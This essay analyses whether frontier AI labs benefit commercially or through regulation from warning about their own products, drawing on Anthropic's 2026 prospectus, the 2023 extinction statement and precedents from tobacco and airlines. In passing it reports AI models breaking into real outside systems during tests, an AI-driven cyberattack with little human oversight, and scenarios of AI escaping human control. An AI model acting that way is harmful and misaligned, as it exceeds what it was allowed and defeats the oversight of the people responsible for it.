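# Do firms profit from warning about their own products? AI companies and the precedents in tobacco, medicines and chemicals

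## Company warnings and the ways they can pay

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, regularly warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they also sell AI and raise very large sums to improve it. Some observers see the warnings as advertising, others as an attempt to influence regulation, and others as honest alarm or a mixture of motives.

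The 2026 share sale by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, is a concrete case for this disagreement. On 26 October the company filed an S-1, the prospectus that US securities rules require before a company first sells shares to the public. The filing said that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could “pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity”, and that people inside and outside the company had raised this concern, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The shares still sold on 19 November at a price above the range first proposed to investors, and the sale raised $81.34 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026).

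The law partly explains why Anthropic warned investors about the risks of AI. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) points out that any company that goes public in the United States must list the risks to its investors. But Ortutay also describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, as in some ways the company's “main selling point”. And the people who run frontier labs were giving such warnings years before any of their companies had to write a prospectus.

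### Warnings from 2015 to 2026

A risk statement is anything a firm says about the danger of its own product, from a chief executive's speech to a legally required label. The best-known early warning in this field falls just outside that definition because Sam Altman wrote it in 2015, before OpenAI, the lab he went on to lead, existed. He then headed Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence “probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity”. In a second post, which a reader later copied into *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, he asked governments to regulate its development and thanked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, for reading drafts. That June, he told a conference audience that AI would probably “lead to the end of the world”, though “in the meantime,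 there’ll be great companies”. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) quotes the remark from a Business Insider report.

OpenAI warned about a particular product on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that generates text. It withheld the full version because of “concerns about malicious applications of the technology” (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

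On 30 May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence hosted by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. They declared that “mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority”, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three competing labs: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, also signed, as did more than a hundred professors of AI. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

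Amodei has also estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI could destroy humanity, according to a February 2024 column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found the wording of the prospectus unsurprising because Amodei had said as much for years.

By 2026 the warnings were more closely tied to the products on sale. In September, Ortutay reported, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also warned investors that, because its models now contribute to its own research, AI could advance “beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models”.

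### Whom each form of warning binds

These examples take different forms, and the forms bind different people. A risk statement binds someone if it obliges them to act, to hold back for a period, or to pay damages if the statement turns out to be false.

| Form | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, interview or blog post | Altman's posts of 2015 | Almost nobody; the speaker can change course the next day |
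| Open letter | The extinction statement of 2023 | The signatories, and only through their reputations |
| Technical report | The paper that OpenAI published with GPT-2 | The researchers, who must stand by results that others may test |
| Withheld release | The full GPT-2 model | The firm, which gives up use or sales for as long as it keeps to the decision |
| Securities filing | Anthropic's S-1 | The company, its directors and its underwriters, who can owe investors damages for serious errors and omissions |
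| Compelled label | The health warning on a cigarette packet | Every seller of the product, in words that the law supplies |

The signatories of the 2023 open letter called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, without specifying whose priority it should be or what anyone should do. Altman and Amodei could therefore sign it and keep training larger models without breaking their word. The Center for AI Safety organised the letter to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many of their colleagues took them seriously, and a short, general sentence suits that purpose well.

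Outsiders can check a firm's technical report only if the firm publishes enough supporting material, and a firm that withholds a model because it may be dangerous also withholds the best means of testing whether it is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a similar complaint about GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI had released a smaller model and a paper but withheld the larger trained model, the training code and the full dataset, and EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at danger without providing evidence.

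Companies face the heaviest legal consequences for warnings they make in securities filings. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that existential risk had for years been an "unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", whereas management makes a legal representation when it lists a risk factor. That is true, but shareholders may sue over a danger the company left out and have much less reason to sue over a listed danger that never arrives. Careful lawyers will therefore list almost every danger, so a mention of extinction in a prospectus is weaker evidence of what managers believe than the threat of liability would suggest.

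A compelled label is even weaker evidence. A cigarette maker that prints a mandatory warning reveals nothing about its own views, because its competitors must print the same warning. The S-1 falls somewhere in between, because the law requires a section on risk but lets the company choose the words.

### Five channels of profit

One way a warning can benefit a company is by making its product look powerful, since a machine that could destroy humanity must be remarkable. In the 2024 Axios column, technology editor Scott Rosenberg called this a “self-serving view” that puts the builders' work at the centre of the universe. OpenAI put praise and alarm close together in the GPT-2 announcement, describing state-of-the-art performance on many benchmarks and, two sentences later, explaining why the public could not have the model.

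Warnings can also attract capital and staff. Amodei had raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic by the time Axios reported his estimate of the odds of catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. The same reputation can harm the company when employees take it seriously. Coxon resigned after four months and accused the frontier labs of “gambling with our lives” in a warning that drew 142 million views on X, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that September.

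A third way a warning can pay is through regulation. If it leads to rules that cost competitors more than they cost the firm that gave it, the firm gains an advantage. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Altman's second post of 2015 proposed measures that could have this effect, whether or not he intended it. He wanted regulation to “slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys”, and suggested outside reviews of code and generous research funding for groups that complied. A large laboratory can afford an outside review more easily than a small one. Warnings may also influence which dangers lawmakers attend to. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the labs with the US cigarette companies, whose executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm with calls for more research. On this account,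 the cigarette makers spread doubt about a present danger, while AI companies focus the debate on possible future ones.

The fourth channel is protection from lawsuits. A customer or shareholder who received a clear warning will find it harder to argue later that the company hid the danger. Anthropic's list of risk factors gives the company this protection whether or not anyone there believes the list.

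Finally, a firm may sell the remedy, or a substitute that it presents as safer. When Altman spoke about the end of the world in June 2015, he mentioned that he had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research. Anthropic makes a broader offer. Ortutay notes that the company courts business customers by stressing safety and presents its share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI.

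Different channels reward different kinds of warning. A vivid warning is useful in advertising, while a defence against lawsuits requires a complete and rather boring one. A warning that helps to sell a safer brand can also provoke rules that restrict the brand. So it is seldom enough to say that a company “benefits from fear” without specifying the channel, and each channel leaves different evidence.

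### One firm or the whole industry

A warning can also increase the sales of the firm that issues it while reducing those of the industry as a whole. Suppose that a firm has 20% of a market worth $100 billion a year, and that its warning frightens away a tenth of all buyers, shrinking the market to $90 billion. The firm now needs a share of just over 22.2% to sell as much as before. If its share rises to 25%, its sales grow from $20 billion to $22.5 billion, while its competitors' sales fall from $80 billion to $67.5 billion.

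A warning can also help a company's competitors. If it persuades investors that AI in general is immensely powerful, they may fund every lab, including those that never warned anybody. The company that gave the warning then bears any harm from it but shares the benefit with its competitors. Of the five channels, the impression of power is the most likely to benefit a whole industry in this way, while a safer substitute mainly helps its owner. The 2023 extinction statement is hard to explain as a bid for advantage over other frontier labs, because the leaders of three of them signed it. It could still have served those labs jointly, for instance against smaller companies or developers who give their models away.

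Losses also spread between companies. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier model, even a competitor's, could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Axios described the labs as "in full panic" about public dislike of AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who advocates beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were necessary. If the labs had intended the year's warnings to promote the industry, the plan was going badly by then.

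### Sequence, cause and intent

People often treat three claims about these warnings as one: that a gain followed the warning, that the warning caused the gain, and that the firm gave the warning in order to gain. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the Anthropic share sale shows how much the three can differ.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and sold its shares 24 days later for a record sum. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that existing stockholders were also selling shares, and that the company would receive nothing from those sales. The buyers gained from the first day's rise in price. The shares opened 34% above the offer price and stood about 14% above it by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

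Showing that the warnings raised the share price would require knowing what the shares would have fetched without them, which nobody can observe. The available comparisons offer little support for the claim. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, about 1,200% more than a year earlier, which is reason enough for investors to be interested. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June with 38 pages of risk factors, compared with Anthropic's 93. Public alarm also seems to have threatened the sale. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported that in early November potential investors doubted that Anthropic could keep to its timetable. The share sale can neither confirm nor rule out a slower effect, in which years of warnings built the reputation that won the customers who produced the revenue. In that case, the revenue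 would not be a rival explanation.

Intent is even harder to establish. The law required the risk section, so its existence is not evidence of motive, and its tone does not suggest a sales pitch built on fear. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down “quite a lot”. Altman's 2015 posts count against the view that the warnings began as marketing for OpenAI, which had yet to be founded, although as an investor in start-ups he already had a stake in technology.

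The origin of the 2023 statement supports the same conclusion. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, proposed the single sentence. He later told Canadian parliamentarians that the description of extinction risk as a “corporate PR stunt” was “demonstrably false”, because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic (testimony at openparliament.ca). He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. His testimony is good evidence of where the idea came from, but it cannot show what each executive hoped for when signing.

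A company may warn about its product to make money and fail, or it may profit from a warning it would have given anyway. Neither is evidence about whether the danger is real. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that the race to build superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, make this last point in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, where they ask readers to judge the technical case and ignore executives' schemes. The British politician Darren Jones took a similar line in September 2026. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he wrote that the debate ranged from “the end of humanity” to “marketing hype” ahead of share sales, and that “either way, governments must now step in”. This argument may be enough to justify a treaty, but it is less useful to a regulator deciding how far to rely on a company's own account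 of its product, since much of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from the firms that build them.

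## The view that the warnings are advertising

People began to suspect that frontier labs warn in order to sell almost as soon as the labs' leaders signed the extinction statement of May 2023. A day later, *The real reason companies are warning that AI is as bad as nuclear war* (Griffin, 2023) described the statement as “something like a reverse marketing campaign”. Griffin wrote that while most technology companies promise to change their customers' lives, these companies were announcing that their products could end them, which also showed how much they thought they had to offer. He called the danger “very real indeed”, but asked why the people creating it were the ones announcing it.

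### Criti-hype

The idea behind this suspicion is older than the statement and was first applied to critics of technology. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word criti-hype for criticism that repeats a technology's inflated claims of power and presents them as dangers. If a company boasts that its software can read shoppers' minds, a critic who denounces the software as mind control has accepted the boast and is giving the company free publicity. Vice, which interviewed Vinsel on a podcast, applied the idea to social media, genetics and AI, describing the claim that they could ruin us all as “what people tell you when they're selling something”.

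The critic Vinsel describes helps the seller by mistake. A mistake is less likely when the head of a lab gives the warning, because that person is both the critic and the seller.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related argument in their book *The AI Con*. According to KQED's introduction to an interview with them, they see AI's “boosters”, who promise a world run by benign machines, and its “doomers”, who fear a world destroyed by hostile ones, as two sides of the same coin. Both groups assume that AI is, or soon will be, immensely powerful, and Bender and Hanna argue that both ignore the harm it does now. The doomers promote AI safety with “fake scenarios” meant to frighten people, according to a review of the book, netwars' *The AI Con* (2025).

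Bender and Hanna also write, in a passage quoted by Eye magazine, that people concerned about humanity's future might be expected to work on climate change, but “instead what we see is a mad dash towards ever-larger models” that use more and more energy. This is a fair challenge to companies that warn about AI while building it, but it doesn't apply to academics who warn about AI and don't build it. The word “fake” is also harder to defend now than when the book went to press in late 2024, because Anthropic's models have since broken into real outside systems during tests.

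### The argument in four steps

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, gave one of the clearest recent versions of the argument. The most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, wrote Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and nothing could be more powerful than a technology that can cause extinction. A machine able to end civilisation, he joked, “can surely handle some work emails on your behalf”. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

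1. A product that could cause a catastrophe must be very powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay for power.
3. The companies know this.
4. Their warnings are therefore part of the sales pitch.

Serazio does not really need the third step. He says the warnings help to sell AI “intentional or not”, and that a statement can be “both alarmist and advertising”. He includes the warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and insisted that the danger was no marketing stunt. A man who has left the company is not selling its product, so Serazio's claim has to be about the effect of the warnings, and it explains little about why anyone gives them.

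In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on the possibility that AI systems could design their own successors and escape human control. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He compares it to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. He argues that labs that believe their warnings must stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that labs that don't believe them are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. In a New York Times column, quoted at length in West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), he suggests that insincere labs might want to make the technology look powerful before a share offering, attract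 engineers from a culture that already fears AI, or obtain regulation that holds back smaller competitors.

Newport's two options describe what the labs ought to do. They leave out people who believe in the danger and carry on anyway, which some may do because they expect a less careful competitor to build the same thing. Newport rejects this excuse, and he may be right, but a warning is not an advertisement just because the person giving it sincerely believes a bad excuse for continuing.

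Sam Altman has also accused Anthropic of “fear-based marketing”. He is a competitor, and his own company withheld GPT-2 in 2019, citing its dangers, so his remark is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. It is better evidence for the third step, because it shows that at least one head of a frontier lab understands that fear can sell AI.

### When danger implies useful power

Danger implies some kind of power, but warnings work as advertising only if customers can use that power. An engineered virus could kill millions of people, but a business could not use one for everyday work such as answering email. Newport's burning truck has the same problem, since a fire hazard gives buyers no reason to want a truck. His comparison counts against the advertising view. If no ordinary company would warn about its products this way, an ordinary wish to sell things does not easily explain why the labs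 do.

A warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise its usefulness when the same ability produces both. Computer security is the best example, because a model that can find a way into a bank's systems can also find the holes the bank needs to close. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 because of its skill at hacking, companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft agreed to use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The danger came from general improvements in the model, not from special training in hacking, so even a buyer with no interest in security could take the warning as good news about the product.

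Warnings about loss of control make less attractive advertising. A system that could escape its makers would have to be good at planning, programming and probably persuasion, all of which customers want. But customers also want a system that does what they ask. Anyone who fully believed the warning would conclude that the product was more capable but less obedient than they had thought, and might well keep it off the company network.

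The gravest warnings also concern systems that nobody can buy yet. Customers can test the model they pay for, but investors pay for a share of future profits, which makes them the likelier audience for claims about enormous future power. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes how such claims could keep attracting money. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" places the transformation of civilisation at an undefined future date, so nobody can check the promise and investment can continue. The paper bases this account on its interpretation of statements by the field's leaders. It does not compare the funds raised by companies that did and did not warn, so it proposes a mechanism but does not show how strong it is.

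### Whether buyers reward talk of danger

Airlines decided long ago that firms do not profit from warning about their own products. By the 1930s they had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flying, large stretches of water or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites the historian Richard Popp for this. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. One aviation security expert says the bombing persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

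Gioino thinks that Anthropic is repeating the airlines' old mistake with the general public, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. But use of AI kept climbing, so public distrust doesn't reliably predict sales. Gioino also accepts that the warnings worked on engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who took them as a sign of diligence, though these people were perhaps inclined to trust Anthropic already. This partly supports the advertising view, since the warnings may well have won business. However, they did so by making the company look careful, whereas in the four-step argument they work by making the product look powerful.

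Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. Gavin Baker complained on a podcast in August 2026 that Dario Amodei was feeding the public's hostility to AI. That hostility has contributed to opposition to data centres, and Baker fears it is making business difficult for AI companies. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei replied that people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry for reasons that go back decades, and that “a glitzy marketing campaign” would not help. Neither man produced evidence on how much the warnings had contributed to the hostility. Still, an investor's wish for the warnings to stop counts somewhat against the view that they are advertising.

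### The television advertisement of July 2026

In one case, talk of danger was clearly advertising, because Anthropic paid to broadcast it. The company launched the campaign on 9 July with *Inviting hard questions* (2026), which says that the public has many difficult questions about AI and that “it's our job to address them”. The 90-second main film appeared extensively during the football World Cup, according to STALKR's *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026). STALKR, which helped the agency Mother London develop the film, describes some of the pictures as “outright provocative imagery” and says that the work went through several rounds of research.

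Anthropic's advertisement opens on a burning house. Over what looks like surveillance footage of faces in a crowd, a voice asks whether AI can be trusted. Another asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones (Landymore, 2026, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*). In the more hopeful second half, one speaker wonders whether AI could make her a better teacher and mother, and another wonders whether it might cure diseases.

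Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. A widely shared post mocked the company for answering the question of how to stop a dangerous superintelligence with half a second of American gravestones. According to *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*, in Fast Company Middle East, a playful advertisement from an AI company seems to make light of serious problems, while a solemn one looks insincere.

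The film shows that Anthropic was willing to use fear of AI to promote itself. It is much weaker evidence for the claim that danger implies power, because it hardly mentions what Claude can do. It presents Anthropic as a company that shares the viewer's worries, which is closer to advertising a safer brand. The angry posts do not show that the film failed, because people who post about an advertisement are unrepresentative of those who saw it.

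### The argument from timing

In early June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they had confidentially filed for initial public offerings (IPOs). Within days, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that other developers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. OpenAI then suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims made for AI, as saying that the proposals struck him as “pre-IPO marketing” and as an attempt to answer public hostility to AI.

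Marcus describes a different sort of marketing from Serazio's. In his version, the companies want to calm people who dislike AI, and impressing those people with its power would be counterproductive. He has a point that Anthropic gave up very little by offering to pause. The company would pause only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, and hardly anyone expects that condition to hold soon.

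The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence of a financial motive than it seems. OpenAI has been calling since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI's abilities, long before its share sale was in view. The labs also raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before some financial event. Anthropic completed a funding round in May 2026 and announced its confidential filing the next month. Product launches are even more frequent. If a company releases a model every four to six weeks, as The Star reports both labs do, a warning issued on a random day will fall within about three weeks of a launch. To show that money drives the timing, one would have to count the warnings and find that they cluster before share sales and funding rounds more than chance would produce, and Marcus's remark includes no such count.

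### “The worst sales pitch I've ever seen”

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026) that if the warnings are advertising, they are remarkably bad advertising. He imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a Cursed Microwave, which cooks food perfectly, paralyses the whole family so that they can never work again, and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith says that he would show the salesman out and call the FBI, and that the big labs' message to the world is only a modest step away from this pitch.

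Smith is less critical of the talk of extinction than his title suggests. He thinks the labs' fears are sincere, and he finds their promise to make human workers obsolete a more foolish sales pitch than their warnings of extinction. He even rewrites the warnings to make commercial sense, by having a company say that its version of the product is less likely to kill you and that regulation can reduce the danger further. That is a fairly good pitch for a company with a reputation for safety.

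Smith's microwave comparison also assumes that the product endangers the household that buys it. Much of the labs' business is with companies, where a manager can buy AI to do clerical work and a clerk loses the job. A warning that AI will replace office workers could therefore horrify the public and still interest the manager. Even if the warnings put buyers off, they could still be meant as advertising, since companies pay for bad advertisements every year. Smith gives a good reason to doubt that anyone designed the warnings to win over the public, but he does not rule out that they appeal to business buyers, who are fewer but have larger budgets.

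### What the view predicts

If warnings sell AI by making it look powerful, sales should rise after a warning, especially to customers who want the ability it described. A warning about hacking, for example, should attract customers who want help with security. Competitors with similar models should also gain. If warnings instead make one company look more careful than its competitors, that company should take customers from them.

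If the warnings work as advertising, investors should pay more after a warning than after an equally impressive announcement without one. This is hard to test because labs often publish the warning and the test scores together, so a rise in a company's value might be due entirely to the scores.

If the warnings are advertising, they should also grow stronger as a share sale approaches and feature prominently in the documents that investors read. Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the existential danger, which does not fit this prediction well. A company that warns in order to sell should also stop once the warnings start to drive customers away. If it continues, the advertising view requires that the company has misjudged its market.

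## The view that the warnings are meant to shape regulation

A warning that puts customers off can still be profitable if it changes the law in the company's favour. Critics of the frontier labs disagree about which change the labs want. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, and Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, think the labs spread fear to get strict rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch think talk of distant catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now, and so spares the labs from rules.

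These two arguments, the barrier argument and the distraction argument, conflict. Sacks blames fear of AI for a rush to regulate, while Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the same fear reinforces "calls for unregulated progress". A lab could in principle want both strict rules for future models and no rules for the products it sells today. But anyone who accuses the labs of this needs separate evidence that they pursue each aim.

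### Rules that only large firms can afford

Sacks made the best-known version of the barrier argument in October 2025, when he was the White House's chief adviser on AI. He accused Anthropic of “running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering” and blamed it for a “state regulatory frenzy” that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Dario Amodei published a reply to what he called “inaccurate claims” about the company's policies. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic “one of the good guys” (Fortune, 2025), but his praise is weak evidence because his firm owns part of the company.

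Regulatory capture means regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and that it then works mainly for their benefit. A few firms with millions of dollars at stake will hire lobbyists, while customers who each lose a few dollars will hardly notice. Stigler listed control over the entry of new competitors among the favours an industry can ask of the state.

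Sacks explained how this might work for AI after Amodei published a plan for new laws on 30 November 2026. The plan included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the labs. Sacks called these “fixed costs that big labs can absorb” and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

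Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost every AI company a fixed $10 million a year, however much it sells. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 billion and 50% for a firm with sales of $20 million, so the smaller firm will probably close. The large firm also loses $10 million, so it profits only if it wins enough business from the firms that leave. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $25 million of new sales, or 0.25% of its revenue, to break even.

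Steven Salop and David Scheffman, who named the strategy of raising rivals' costs in 1983, pointed out that a firm can profit from it even if its rivals stay in business. If higher costs force the rivals to raise their prices, the firm can raise its own as well.

The details of a rule can matter as much as its total cost. If a law makes toymakers pay an outside laboratory $1,000 to test each design for lead, a company that sells a million copies of one toy pays a tenth of a cent per toy, while a workshop that sells 200 wooden trains pays $5 per train. If the large company then persuades the regulator to let it test toys in its own laboratories, it may avoid even that fee. Lead does poison children, so the company could gain this advantage without exaggerating the danger.

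Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for the US government's consumer protection agency, described in 1983 how honest campaigners and profiteers can support the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral reasons.

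In the AI version of "bootleggers and Baptists", researchers who fear a catastrophe make the moral case for regulation, and the labs profit from it. Yandle's Baptists were sincere and did not need to coordinate with the bootleggers. The bootleggers' profits also did not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. The comparison is harder to apply to AI because one person can have both motives. Amodei may want a law because he fears his own product, and he may also own shares that the law would make more valuable.

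### Whose costs would rise

Each large lab's most serious competitors are the other large labs, and a rule that cost a lab $10 million would not trouble any of them. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was more than 3,000 times that amount. Such a rule would protect the large labs as a group against newcomers, but many small AI companies pay to build their products on the labs' models, so a lab that drove them out of business would lose customers.

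Amodei's plan would also impose costs that are not fixed. He proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before a lab may use a new model to help develop the next one, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. A delay costs the most for the company whose waiting model is most valuable, which is likely to be a leading lab. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against audits than against the waiting period, and even for audits it depends on which companies the law would cover.

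The barrier argument is more convincing when the rivals are developers of open-weight models, who publish the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. These models threaten the labs' prices because businesses can use them without paying the developer. Developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a law requiring companies to monitor or withdraw their models might amount to a ban on open-weight models.

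LeCun has made this argument since 2023. That year he warned that early regulation could strengthen the largest companies, and he called their belief that only they could be trusted with AI “incredibly arrogant”, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Anthropic later reported an AI-driven cyberattack that it said had involved almost no human oversight. When Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open competitors, The Decoder reported.

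By November 2026 LeCun was saying that Amodei had been “hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal” ever since GPT-2. He was replying to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Amodei had testified that nobody can monitor a model or take it back after its developer publishes the weights. That is true, and wanting to protect the public is as much a reason to point it out as wanting to protect a market. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open models.

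LeCun also called Amodei “deluded” in an interview that autumn, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. This is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Amodei hypes the dangers to stay in control, because if he is deluded, he believes his own warnings. Perhaps he believes in the danger and also enjoys the control that rules would give him. If so, he might well warn the public even if no competitor would be harmed.

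Many of the people who make the barrier argument have money or careers at stake. LeCun worked for Meta when it was giving its models away, and now chairs an AI company of his own. Marc Andreessen, who warned in 2023 of “a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors” (Fortune, 2023), is a venture capitalist with many start-ups to protect. Joe Lonsdale is a more interesting case because he has invested in Anthropic and would normally profit from an oligopoly that included it. Yet in September 2026 he said that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting risked creating an oligopoly, even though he was proud to back Anthropic (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Market Control?*). However, he also invests in other technology companies, which the rules might hurt.

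Sacks still wants some legal constraints on the labs. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told both companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop seeking an exemption from competition law “so you can form a cartel”. He also told them to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, the rules under which a maker pays for the harm its product does. Liability has an advantage over fixed fees because it costs careless companies more than careful ones and need not burden a harmless start-up. But courts usually award damages after someone has been hurt, which would be too late if the labs are right about the scale of the danger.

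### Distant catastrophe and present harm

Whittaker made the distraction argument to the Thomson Reuters Foundation in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement appeared. She said that doomsday predictions overshadowed the harm AI was already doing, and that the technology industry had too much influence over attempts to regulate it (Malay Mail, 2023). Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, has said that regulation today is what “really scares these companies”.

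In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list present harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. Rules against these harms would affect products already on the market. Hanna and Bender think the labs' research reports “misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios”, and complain that AI executives made only “toothless voluntary commitments” when they met President Biden in the summer of 2023.

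AlgorithmWatch's Kayser-Bril gives a similar account of Europe. When the European Commission wrote about the risks of AI in 2021, it did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the extinction story worked and kept telling it.

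His account shows that the warnings reached one powerful politician, but not that they made her want a weaker law. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but the European Union added them before adopting the Act in 2024. Fear of future AI may also have helped to strengthen parts of the Act, even if it helped to weaken others.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by AlgorithmWatch's Müller and Spielkamp, explains why a company might be comfortable talking about extinction. If people keep control of AI, the company's profits continue, and if they lose control and everyone dies, profits no longer matter, so the danger does not reduce expected dividends. But this argument covers only the danger itself. A government that took the danger seriously might stop a lab from training its next model, which would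 reduce dividends considerably. A smaller disaster could also bankrupt a lab, since survivors could sue it.

Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but object mainly that attention to them crowds out other concerns. As an example of influence, they describe a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on AI safety research. In 2022 the fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. But Open Philanthropy is not a frontier lab, so this is better evidence that Yandle's Baptists had gained access to the Senate than that his bootleggers had.

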